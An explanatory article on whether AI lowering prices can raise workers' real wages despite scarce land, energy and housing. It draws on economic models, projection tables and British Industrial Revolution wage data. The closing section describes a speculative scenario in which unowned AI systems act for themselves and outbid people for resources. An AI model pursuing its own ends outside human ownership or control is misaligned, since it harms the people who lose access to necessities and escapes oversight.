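# Do falling prices from AI raise human real wages? The objection from scarce land, energy and housing

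## Real wages and the argument that cheaper goods raise them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lower wages by doing tasks that people now do, but it could also lower the prices of what workers buy by doing those tasks more cheaply. Some economists and technology executives expect prices to fall further than wages, so that workers could buy more even with smaller paychecks. Critics reply that land, energy, housing and a few other inputs will stay scarce however capable the machines become, and that the cost of living may therefore fall more slowly than either wages or the price of manufactured goods.

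### Wages, prices and incomes

The nominal wage is a worker's pay in money, and the real wage is what that pay can buy. Economists calculate the real wage by dividing the nominal wage by a price index, which is a weighted average of the prices of the goods workers buy.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and a standard basket of goods costs $100, so the wage buys ten baskets. AI then halves the wage, to $500, and cuts the price of the basket by three quarters, to $25. The wage now buys twenty baskets, so the real wage has doubled. If the wage had instead fallen by 80 percent, to $200, it would buy only eight. Even a large fall in prices therefore raises the real wage only if it is proportionally larger than the fall in pay.

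Economists also use the product wage, the wage measured in units of what the economy produces. In an economy with a single good, the product wage and the real wage are equal. They can differ widely where workers spend much of their pay on housing and the economy mostly produces other things.

Real income is broader than either, because it is the purchasing power of everything a person receives, including rent, dividends and government transfers. A shareholder whose wage drops to zero may still grow richer, while someone with no property and no transfers has only the wage. The labor share is the fraction of total output paid as wages, so the average product wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. If output per worker doubles while the labor share drops from 60 to 20 percent, average income doubles and the average product wage falls by a third.

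### Cheaper production and the supply of money

Technology executives often make the optimistic claim in terms of deflation, a fall in the general price level. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called AI "massively deflationary" at a company town hall, as Tangermann reports in *Big Spenders*. Elon Musk guessed in late 2025 that output would grow faster than the money supply within about three years and that deflation might follow, according to Fortune (2025). He was still making the argument in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that robots would run out of things to do for humans.

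Musk's version mixes two causes of price changes, output and total spending. If output doubles while the total amount of money spent stays the same, the average price halves. If the central bank lets spending double as well, prices stay the same and money incomes double. People can buy twice as much in both cases, because twice as much exists. Monetary policy determines only whether the gain appears as lower prices or higher pay. A credit crunch, by contrast, can push prices down without any extra output. Wages and sales then tend to fall along with prices, debts become harder to repay, and the average person can buy no more than before.

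So deflation is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to raise real wages. If AI does raise them, it will more likely do so without deflation, because most central banks aim for slightly rising prices.

For the moment, the AI boom is pushing some prices up. In May, Fortune (2026) reported soaring prices for memory chips and a Goldman Sachs forecast that computers and non-Apple smartphones would cost roughly 10 percent more this year. It also cited Thomas Carroll, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, who calculated that the prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Deutsche Bank had asked several AI tools about inflation, and their answers amounted to a forecast that the downward pressure on prices is real but overstated and that heavy investment could raise prices first. These observations concern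 a construction boom and are weak evidence about prices once the data centers are running.

### The optimistic argument

Altman stated the price half of the argument in his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, writing that "The price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically". In the same sentence he conceded that luxury goods and inherently limited resources such as land may rise in price even more dramatically. Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described the mechanism. Robots would build more robots and data centers would help build more data centers, until the cost of intelligence fell close to the cost of electricity.

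An argument about real wages also has to cover pay. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Firms use AI for a task when it lowers the cost of that task.
2. Competition forces firms to pass the saving on to their customers.
3. AI reaches enough of the economy to lower the price index of what workers buy, and does more than make a few products cheap.
4. Nominal wages either hold up or fall by a smaller proportion than that price index.
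5. Real wages therefore rise.

Most of the disagreement among economists concerns the fourth step. One defense of it comes from history and another from a mathematical proof.

The economist Benjamin Jones defends the argument with historical evidence in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, March 2026). In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers were in agriculture, compared with fewer than 2 percent now. Machines took over nearly all of that work, yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, and labor still receives about two thirds of national income. Combine harvester makers do well, but they are a tiny part of the economy.

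Computing has followed the same pattern. In the minute a person needs to multiply two four-digit numbers, a smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications, using electricity that costs a five-thousandth of the person's pay for that minute. Yet business investment in computer equipment and software has peaked at around 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output. When machines become this productive, their output becomes nearly free and buyers spend their money on other things.

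Much of what consumers pay for goods goes to tasks that people still do. Farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips sells for around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and retailing, which still take a lot of human work. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts toward the tasks that have not become more efficient. Jones concludes that workers should hope for AI that is much better than they are at the tasks it takes over, because an AI only slightly better than a person would eliminate the job and barely lower the price.

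The two histories are good evidence for a world in which plenty of human tasks remain and displaced workers can move into them. Jones acknowledges the second condition by recalling the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm laborers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines destroyed equipment and burned buildings. Districts with other jobs had few or no riots. A third condition, which the corn example doesn't show, is that the bottleneck has to be human work. If building plots are scarce instead, the money goes to the people who own them.

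Full automation, in which machines can do all the work that people do, more cheaply than people do it today, would remove the human bottlenecks. Jones thinks it is far off, but he makes the optimistic case for wages under it in a footnote. A shoemaker who competes with a cheap machine has to sell shoes for much less and so earns less. But machines have also cut the price of everything else the shoemaker buys, so an hour of shoemaking can still buy a good living. Jones likens this to David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country gains from trading even with a partner that is better at making everything. He worries more about extreme inequality under full automation, with nearly all income going to the owners of machines, than about an absolute fall in living standards.

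The footnote assumes the shoemaker can still get leather, tools and a workshop on terms no worse than before. If the owners of machines can use the same resources more profitably, the shoemaker has to outbid them or work with less.

### The theorem of Caselli and Manning

The mathematical defense is more general, because it does not depend on which tasks machines take over. Two economists at the London School of Economics, Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, asked whether new technology of any kind could lower wages across the board. They compared economies that had fully adjusted to their technology, one more advanced than the other, and made four main assumptions:

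- Returns to scale are constant, so that doubling every input doubles output.
- The interest rate is constant.
- Markets are perfectly competitive, so that prices equal unit costs.
- Rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, so that one price index serves everyone (and the cost of necessities has no separate place in the analysis).

The simplest case has one type of worker and one good, which people can consume, use up in production or install as capital. Set its price at 1. Output *Y* comes from a production function *F*(*L*, *X*, *K*, θ), where *L* is labor, *X* is intermediate goods, *K* is capital and θ is the level of technology. Each unit of intermediate goods costs 1. Each unit of capital costs *r* + δ a year, the interest rate plus depreciation. Under constant returns and competition, payments to the inputs use up the whole of output. The wage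 bill is therefore what remains after the other inputs have had their share:

*wL* = *Y* − *X* − (*r* + δ)*K*

Now let technology improve slightly while the number of workers stays the same. Firms may change how much capital and how many intermediate goods they use, so the wage bill changes through three terms:

*L* · d*w*/dθ = ∂*F*/∂θ + (∂*F*/∂*X* − 1) · d*X*/dθ + (∂*F*/∂*K* − *r* − δ) · d*K*/dθ

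Firms buy intermediate goods until the last unit adds exactly 1 to output, and they rent capital until the last unit adds exactly *r* + δ. Both brackets are therefore zero, and only the first term survives:

*L* · d*w*/dθ = ∂*F*/∂θ > 0

The right-hand side is the extra output that better technology gets from unchanged inputs. It is positive by the definition of an improvement, so the wage must rise. Suppose output is 100, of which 20 pays for intermediate goods, 25 for capital and 55 for labor. An invention raises output from the same inputs to 105. Intermediate goods and capital still receive 20 and 25, so workers receive 60. Capital earns only its usual return because investors can always build more of it at the same cost. The gain goes to workers because their number can't be increased in the same way.

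With many goods and many types of worker, the conclusions are weaker. Result 1 is that better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumption goods. Caselli and Manning cite several studies in which investment goods have become relatively cheaper. Memory-chip prices jumped in 2026, contrary to that trend, but a temporary shortage matters little when comparing economies that have fully adjusted. Result 2 is that at least one type of worker must gain in real terms, even if investment goods become relatively more expensive. Caselli and Manning used more cautious wording in the published version, *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), calling it unlikely that new technology would lower wages for all workers.

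Neither result rules out wage losses in particular occupations. Some wages can fall to zero while the average rises, and the labor share can also fall if the capital stock grows enough. But Caselli and Manning show that everyone gains if workers can move freely between occupations, or if governments tax the winners among workers to compensate the losers.

The theorem is least informative about full automation. If firms can build robots identical to people, labor is no longer the one input in fixed supply. Once the economy had fully adjusted, wages and prices would both be zero, so the real wage, which is wages divided by prices, would be undefined. Caselli and Manning accept that their method does not suit this case. They also show that the proof fails if production depends on another fixed factor, such as land.

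### When better robots raise the return to capital

Two of the other assumptions can fail without any scarcity of natural resources. If technology raises the interest rate, the equation for the wage acquires a second term:

*L* · d*w*/dθ = ∂*F*/∂θ − *K* · d*r*/dθ

Caselli and Manning treated this as hypothetical. In standard models, the interest rate depends on how fast the economy grows and how impatient people are to consume, and Caselli and Manning saw no reason for technology to change that impatience. But the economies in their analysis do not grow once they have fully adjusted, and faster growth is a large part of what many economists expect from advanced AI.

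A two-sector example by Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, shows how much the point matters. One sector uses only robots, and each unit of capital there produces *A* units of output. The other combines workers with equipment. Both make the same good. A fraction *z* of all capital serves as workers' equipment, and total output is

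*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)^α (*BL*)^(1−α)

where *B* is the productivity of labor and α is the share of the second sector's output that goes to equipment. Investors put capital wherever it earns most. Once robots are good enough to be worth using, equipment in the second sector must also earn *A*, or its owners will turn it into robots.

Better robots therefore raise the return that workers' equipment has to match. Capital leaves the second sector until the remaining equipment is scarce enough to earn the higher return, so each worker has less equipment. The wage in this example is proportional to *B* · *A*^(−α/(1−α)). With α at one third, doubling robot productivity cuts equipment per worker by about 65 percent and the wage by about 29 percent, unless *B* rises too.

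The example fits the amended equation exactly. When *A* rises by one unit, output rises by (1 − *z*)*K*, because only that part of the capital stock consists of robots. But the return rises on all capital, so its owners collect an extra *K*. Their gain exceeds the rise in output by *zK*, which comes out of wages.

Cheaper goods cannot restore the real wage in this example, because there is only one good and the wage is already measured in it. Any fall in the good's money price is therefore already counted. The wage does not recover with time alone either. In most models, saving eventually drives a high return back down, but here each robot produces *A* no matter how many there are. The wage recovers only if labor productivity *B* grows fast enough. When α is one third, *B* must grow more than half as fast as *A*.

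Trammell and Korinek point out that wages rise rapidly under other assumptions. If a single production process combines people and machines, and the two contribute even slightly different things, abundant machines make human work more valuable. Their example of falling wages therefore shows only that wages can fall without a natural bottleneck.

Market power can block the second step of the optimistic argument, in which firms pass savings on to customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modeled a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. In their model, displaced workers crowd into other sectors and lower wages there, while the monopolist's fees keep prices from falling as much as costs. Unskilled workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm", first when AI arrives and again when its supplier raises the price.

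### Projections to 2030

The return to capital also determines how workers fare in the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles I. Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September through the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. In the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, AI performs about 4, 12 and 30 percent of the economy's work tasks by 2030. The table gives outcomes at the start of 2030, as percentage differences from an economy without AI. "Cognitive occupations" are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

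| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Average wage | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Total labor income | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Total capital income | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |

The average wage rises in all three scenarios, as the optimists would expect, but by much less than output. In the extreme scenario, the average overstates workers' gains because it covers only people with jobs. Unemployment in that scenario reaches 11.9 percent, and labor as a whole earns almost exactly what it would have earned without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions.

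The wage figures also depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital. The baseline assumes that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below the no-AI path in the extreme scenario, instead of 9.7 percent above it, and 1.6 percent below it in the substantial scenario. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged return, as Caselli and Manning assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 30.1 percent above the no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high value for the baseline because much of the capital is computing equipment, which firms can finance on a world market and build in a year or two.

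The model produces one final good from labor and a single capital good, with no fixed natural inputs such as land, energy or minerals. Because there is only one final good, housing cannot become more expensive relative to anything else. The model can represent a shortage of chips or power plants only as capital responding slowly to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues expect such shortages to fade in the long run, since investors can always build more machines.

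## Fixed factors: how wages can fall while output grows

Investors can build more machines but not more land. If production needs land, or anything else in fixed supply, the theorem that better technology raises wages no longer holds, and output can grow many times over while wages fall.

### Inputs that investment can and cannot multiply

An input is rival if one user's use of it prevents another's. Land, robots and electricity are rival, but software is not, because any number of firms can run the same program at once. Some rival inputs are reproducible, meaning that investment can increase their total supply. Others are fixed factors, which investment cannot increase, and economists often call all of these "land". Rent is the income that the owner of a scarce input receives because it is scarce.

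Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, count land, space, minerals and solar radiation as fixed, and computing hardware, robots, power plants and factories as reproducible. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a human can.) Chips are harder to classify because they are scarce now and Korinek and Suh expect them to be a bottleneck for a while, but firms can build more chips and more factories to make them. The earth holds a fixed amount of the minerals used in chips, although Trammell and Korinek point out that rare-earth metals occur thinly throughout the earth's crust, so miners with enough energy can extract more. Energy is also a mixed case, because investors can build more power plants but can't increase the sunlight that reaches the earth.

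A shortage of chips affects wages differently from a shortage of land, because investment can eventually end it. Korinek and Suh consider a case where AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks but firms lack the chips to run it. At first people still do most of the work, and a chip earns as much as the worker it replaces. Wages fall as chips accumulate. Once machines have taken over the whole batch, further investment raises wages again, provided other tasks still need people, and the return on chips falls to that of any other capital.

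However, an asset in fixed supply earns rent only if there is enough demand for it. Remote desert is fixed in supply but nearly free because few people want it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models automated goods alongside an asset in fixed supply, argues that a fixed stock of computing hardware earns lasting rent only while there is enough demand to use its full capacity.

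### Rent in the wage equation

In Caselli and Manning's theorem, workers receive whatever remains of output after payments for intermediate goods and capital. Suppose production also needs *M* units of a fixed factor, whose owners charge a rent of *q* per unit. Workers and owners now share the remainder:

*wL* + *qM* = *Y* − *X* − (*r* + δ)*K*

A small improvement in technology then gives

*L* · d*w*/dθ + *M* · d*q*/dθ = ∂*F*/∂θ > 0

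Better technology still raises wages and rent combined, but rent can rise by more than that gain, in which case wages fall. Suppose output is 100, of which 45 pays for intermediate goods and capital, 45 goes to workers and 10 goes to landowners. An invention raises output to 105 with the same inputs, which leaves 60 for workers and landowners. If rent doubles to 20, wages fall from 45 to 40.

Caselli and Manning think it plausible that labor is currently the main fixed factor, but concede that another could become important. If robots needed a rare earth, for example, the benefits of new technology might go to its owners rather than to workers. They note that this argument differs from most accounts of how technology harms workers. Here workers lose because machines compete with them for an input, and they can lose even if customers want as much of their work as before.

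Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, writes that land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution and labor was not particularly valuable. Once machines and technology began to accumulate, labor became the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold. The long record of machines raising wages therefore comes from a period when labor could not be manufactured.

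### The return of scarcity

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why rent might rise at workers' expense. They model machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. When a firm adds a machine, its return equals the value of what it produces. The machine also makes labor slightly more plentiful relative to other inputs, so wages fall slightly, and the owners of those inputs gain exactly what the existing workforce loses.

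The effect on wages then depends on whether the other inputs can grow. If they are all reproducible, investors respond to the higher returns by building more of them. In the simplest case, equipment grows in proportion to the combined workforce of people and machines, and the wage returns to its old level. Workers' share of income falls toward zero, but no worker is poorer in absolute terms.

If one of the inputs is land, investors cannot complete this adjustment. The paper's third observation, "Return of Scarcity", is that fixed inputs eventually limit growth, human real wages fall, and the owners of the fixed inputs absorb all the rents. More and more machine workers need the same land, so its price rises. The wage loss, which was temporary when every input could be reproduced, becomes permanent.

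Korinek and Stiglitz add that a government could tax the rent to compensate workers without discouraging production, because a tax does not reduce the amount of land. This transfer would protect workers' incomes but would not raise their wages. The observation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it rests on the assumption that no other technology improves in the meantime.

### A hundredfold increase in machines

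The model of Korinek and Suh gives a magnitude. Output depends on work, whether people or machines do it, and on a fixed factor *M*, which stands for minerals or matter. The two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in which each input's share of income stays constant. A share α goes to work and the remaining 1 − α to the owners of the fixed factor. Once machines are so plentiful that people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, output is *A*(*K* + *L*)^α *M*^(1−α). Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the number of machines that each do one worker's job, and *A* is the general level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds:

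*w* = α*A*(*K* + *L*)^(α−1) *M*^(1−α)

Because α − 1 is negative, the wage falls as the number of machines grows and each worker or machine has less of the fixed factor to work with. The table shows what happens when machines increase the total workforce, *K* + *L*, a hundredfold.

| | Fixed factor earns 10% of output | Fixed factor earns 5% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 63 times as high | 79 times as high |
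| Rent per unit of the fixed factor | 63 times as high | 79 times as high |
| Wage | 37% lower | 21% lower |
| Rise in *A* that would keep the wage unchanged | 58% | 26% |

Fixed factors lower wages only gradually as the workforce of people and machines grows. To halve the wage, that workforce would have to grow about a thousandfold if fixed factors receive 10 percent of income, and about a millionfold if they receive 5 percent. This calculation starts once labor is no longer scarce, so it leaves out whatever workers lost before then.

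If *A* grew by 1 percent a year, it would take about 46 years to make up the loss in the first column and 23 years in the second. But the gain may not last, because a person and a machine do the same job in this model, so better technology raises the return on a machine by the same percentage as the wage. Savers then build more machines until the return is again just enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting, and the wage falls along with the return.

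In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, machines depreciate by 10 percent a year, people discount the future by 4 percent a year, and *A* is 0.5. With those values, the wage under full automation would settle at 0.14 units of output with a fixed factor and at 0.5 without one. The wage in the simulations, which have no fixed factor, starts at about 1.4.

These wage levels deserve little weight. Trammell argued in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that data on today's economy cannot be used to determine what a person would earn beside robots that are perfect substitutes for human workers. Economists can extend the same production function to that case in several equally defensible ways, with arbitrarily different results. His criticism applies to the level at which wages settle, but not to whether more machines raise or lower wages when land is fixed.

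### Wages that peak while human tasks remain

A fixed factor can also reverse wage growth before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the past, so some tasks always require a person. Without a fixed factor, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise forever. If a fixed factor earns 10 percent of output, however, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital.

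This happens because keeping labor scarce takes more capital as automation spreads. Workers earn more than machines only if there is more capital per automated task than there are workers per human task. When machines do 90 percent of tasks, this requires more than nine units of capital per worker, and when they do 99 percent, it requires more than 99. Without a fixed factor, savers keep adding capital and can meet the rising requirement if automation is not too fast. A fixed factor lowers the return on each additional machine, so savers stop at some maximum stock, and further automation eventually requires more capital than that. Workers then crowd into the few remaining human tasks until their work there is worth no more than a machine's.

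This simulation rests on two pessimistic assumptions. It holds *A* constant, so automation is the only kind of progress, and its fixed factor earns more than twice the share that Trammell and Korinek attribute to natural resources today. A smaller share or steady improvement in *A* would probably delay the peak.

### How closely machines replace people

Trammell and Korinek add land to a model in which people and machines need not be perfect substitutes. If land earns 5 percent of output, full automation raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, because machines can build more machines and land slows this growth only a little. But if machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate even when new technology makes both equally more productive, and they fall when it makes only machines more productive.

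If machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, abundant machines make human work more valuable, which offsets some of the pressure from land. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Trammell and Korinek use a substitution parameter, ρ, equal to one minus the inverse of this elasticity, so perfect substitutes have a ρ of 1. When all progress makes capital more productive, the wage is proportional to *Y*^(1−ρ/α), where α is again the share of output that does not go to land. Wages therefore rise with output only if α is greater than ρ. This means the elasticity must be less than one divided by land's share. That limit is 20 if land's share is 5 percent and 10 if it is 10 percent.

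The formula also gives the speed. The next table shows annual wage growth, in percent, when output grows by 10 percent a year.

| Elasticity of substitution between machines and people | Land earns 5% of output | Land earns 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.7 | +4.4 |
| 5 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| 10 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | −0.5 | −1.1 |

With an elasticity of 20, firms cut the number of workers per machine by about 20 percent when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. That is far above today's elasticity between labor and capital, which Trammell and Korinek put at no more than 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar rule for labor and AI, in which the other inputs take the place of land. If those inputs earn a third of output, wages fall only when the elasticity exceeds 3, and the paper places its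 threshold outside the range of existing estimates. But existing estimates describe machines that need people to run them. Under full automation, machines would no longer need people, so the elasticity could be far higher than economists have ever measured.

All these figures assume that land's share of income stays constant. If firms cannot easily substitute machines for land (an elasticity of substitution between land and everything else below 1), land's share grows as machines accumulate and eventually approaches all of output. In the extreme case, every machine and every worker needs its own plot. Once the plots are full, another worker adds nothing to output and the wage is zero. A low rent share today therefore doesn't guarantee a low share in an economy with a hundred times as many machines.

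Trammell and Korinek think such a hard constraint is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. High rents would also give firms a reason to use less land. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land's share kept rising, all technological progress would in the long run go toward making land more productive. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, offers historical support. Farmers have found ways to grow food on less and less land, and products in fixed supply seldom come to dominate spending, because competitors invent alternatives. The original Coca-Cola, for example, made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now. But land as a whole is harder to replace than a single drink, because most substitutes for a plot of land still need space and energy. The essay also lists natural resources among the things that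 could, in principle, dominate the economy in the long run.

### Full automation without falling wages

Trammell's 2025 post shows that full automation does not by itself have to lower wages, though many people think it must, whether or not land is scarce. He supposes that machines become very numerous and productive while the technology that makes people more productive stays the same. In that case, the effect on wages depends on how closely machines can substitute for people and on returns to scale in labor and capital.

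| When labor and capital both double, output … | Close but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| … less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| … doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| … more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Only one of the six cases reliably lowers wages, and it requires decreasing returns. A fixed factor such as land can cause decreasing returns, because if all other inputs double while land stays the same, each worker and machine has half as much land.

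Trammell applies the table to the common question of why anyone would pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replies that, with constant returns, a kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable because it can now produce many goods, so the power plant's owner earns a lot without the worker losing anything. New robots are like new immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once investors have equipped them. This reply assumes that investors can equip everyone. If newcomers and natives must share a fixed amount of land, each has less to work with.

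Trammell's "unclear" case covers the possibility that capital moves out of the equipment people use and into robots, as in the two-sector example, where wages fall even with no land in the model. The table itself assumes all capital is alike. Trammell considers the drag from natural resources weak because they earn a small share of output, and he accepts constant returns as a reasonable approximation near current conditions. But full automation could take the economy very far from those conditions, and he leaves open how strong the drag would then become.

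The cases in which wages rise despite close substitution depend on people still offering something that machines cannot quite match. After full automation, that might be human presence itself, as in a concert or a football match. In the Forethought essay, Trammell takes no stand on whether wages would rise. He writes that the most straightforward models imply they would, but that a scarce input on the customer's side, such as time, could reduce them even to zero. People have a limited number of evenings for concerts. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, an hour with a human performer takes an hour away from something better, and many listeners would decline even a free ticket. Appetite, stamina and room in the house limit demand for human cooking, guiding and craftsmanship in the same way.

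Automated research is a stronger reason for optimism. In a separate version of their model, Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well as production. More machines then produce more discoveries, which raise *A* and output, and some of the extra output is used to build more machines. Beyond a certain degree of automation, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Wages also rise without limit, because even a worker a machine could replace perfectly still produces at least *A*.

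That version has no fixed factor. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors eventually to hold back both production and research, but they do not model the two effects together. Their assumptions about saving give a partial answer for the case where machines are perfect substitutes for workers. In a steadily growing economy with a fixed factor, the wage still equals the return that savers require on a machine. That return is higher when growth is faster, because people who expect to be richer later are less willing to save now. With the values in their main simulations, the wage is 0.14 when output is constant and 0.54 when output grows by 20 percent a year. Faster research would thus raise the wage, but as long as growth stayed at 20 percent, the wage would stay at 0.54, however large output became. It would rise further only if growth accelerated again.

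## Subsistence: whether the cost of staying alive falls with average prices

The models with a fixed factor measure wages in units of output, but people need particular quantities of food, shelter and energy to stay alive. The subsistence basket contains the minimum amounts of these and other necessities that a person can live on, and the subsistence wage is just enough to buy it. If necessities depend more heavily on land than other purchases do, the cost of the basket can rise while average prices fall.

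### Cheap goods and expensive housing

Suppose a worker earns 100, and a unit of goods and a unit of housing each cost 1. The worker spends two thirds of the wage on goods and one third on housing, which buys about 67 units of goods and 33 of housing. The worker needs 20 units of each to survive, so the subsistence wage is 40. Now suppose AI cuts the price of goods to a tenth of what it was, the price of housing triples and the wage falls to 60.

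| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 100 | 60 |
| Price index that allows free substitution | 1 | 0.31 |
| Real wage by that index | 100 | 193 |
| Price index with fixed weights | 1 | 1.07 |
| Real wage by that index | 100 | 56 |
| Cost of the subsistence basket | 40 | 62 |

The real wage has risen by 93 percent or fallen by 44 percent, depending on the price index, and the worker can no longer afford the minimum needed to stay alive.

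The index with free substitution assumes that the worker always spends two thirds of the wage on goods and one third on housing, so it equals 0.1^(2/3) × 3^(1/3), or 0.31. At the new prices the worker would buy 400 units of goods and 6.7 units of housing, which is only a third of the housing the worker needs to survive. In the formula, six times as many goods still more than make up for losing four fifths of the housing. This is because the formula has no minimum for housing, so enough extra goods can make up for almost any loss of space.

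The fixed-weight index measures the cost of the worker's original purchases, which is now about 107. This overstates the loss, because a worker would buy more of what had become cheap. Neither index measures whether the wage covers the necessities. That requires adding up their cost directly, which is 2 for goods and 60 for housing.

Cheaper goods can do little more for this worker, because the minimum amount of housing would take the entire wage even if goods were free. Someone whose pay had fallen from 1,000 to 600 would face the same prices but spend about a tenth of the 600 on the basket. Caselli and Manning's theorem does not account for this difference between rich and poor.

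The numbers only illustrate what is possible. The minimum for housing is also less rigid than the minimum for food, because people can share rooms but each person still needs enough calories to live.

### Housing costs when product wages hold

Housing can make workers worse off even without the pay cut in the example. Korinek and Stiglitz show this in a case where every input to production is reproducible and the product wage does not fall. Workers still compete with everyone else for land to live on. If economic activity is in the center of a city, people with large incomes from property take the best locations, and workers move to cheaper housing at the edge and spend more time commuting. An ordinary price index would miss part of this loss because it does not count commuting time.

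This argument holds under much weaker assumptions than the production models. Richer neighbors are enough to raise housing prices, even if machines use no land. The size of the loss depends on how much housing people can build where they want to live.

If wages fell below the cost of living, the result might be unemployment instead of very low pay. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers who cannot afford enough food do not stay productive, so employers would gain nothing by hiring them at the low wage that would otherwise give everyone a job. Without outside support, people whose work was worth less than their cost of living would be unemployed.

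### Cheap cloth and expensive food in Britain

During the British Industrial Revolution, manufactured goods became cheaper while some necessities stayed expensive. The price of cotton textiles fell rapidly. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that the real rent of land rose slowly.

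Economic historians disagree about how much workers gained during the Industrial Revolution. Charles Feinstein's 1998 series is the most pessimistic of the main estimates. Allen kept Feinstein's money wages but used a different cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark, and later Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, found much larger gains. Crafts compared the four series and used newer estimates of output (*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, 2020).

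| | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Allen | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker | 38% |

Workers received little of the growth on Feinstein's figures and more than kept up with it on Clark's. Much of the dispute concerns the price index. Allen built a new index from the best components of Feinstein's and Clark's in *Pessimism preserved* (2007), and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind the two optimistic series.

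The low estimates do not necessarily mean that employers kept a larger share of output. Crafts divided the same money wages by two price indexes, using the prices of what workers bought to get the real wage and the prices of everything Britain produced to get the product wage. The product wage grew faster throughout the first half of the 19th century, entirely because of relative prices. Workers spent much of their pay on food, which was not getting cheaper, while the goods they produced were. By 1850 the product wage was 65 percent above its 1780 level, compared with 54 percent for output per worker.

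By this calculation the labor share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Allen had found a decline, and a separate calculation in current prices also showed one, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Both historians agree that the share of land rents fell while the share of profits rose. The land share can therefore shrink even when the cost of living limits workers' gains.

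Wages eventually stopped lagging. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent, according to Allen. He explains the delay mainly by capital. New technology raised profits, owners saved part of them, and wages caught up once investment had met the new demand for machines. Other historians put more weight on food prices, which fell after 1870 when American grain reached Britain. Investment was enough to end the delay if capital was the main constraint, but if food was, British workers needed the produce of land on another continent.

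The small gains also look more impressive given population growth. Britain's population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could support without falling wages. Crafts calculates that this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy. Instead, they rose by about 12 percent over those 50 years. Evidently, even slow technological improvement can more than offset pressure on land for a long time. But British wages were already among the highest in Europe and Asia, so this history is better evidence about a lag in living standards than about wages below subsistence.

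### A Malthusian race for land and energy

Korinek and Stiglitz also discuss a more distant and speculative case, in which AI systems act for themselves and people do not or cannot own them. They call the result a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit population growth.

People and AI systems both use resources to increase their numbers. People need food and housing, while AI systems need energy, silicon and aluminum. Human biology changes slowly, so a person needs about as much food as before. The resources needed to run an AI system of a given ability fall quickly, because computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, which is about a 32-fold increase in a decade. AI systems also become more productive, so they can pay more for the resources that both groups need.

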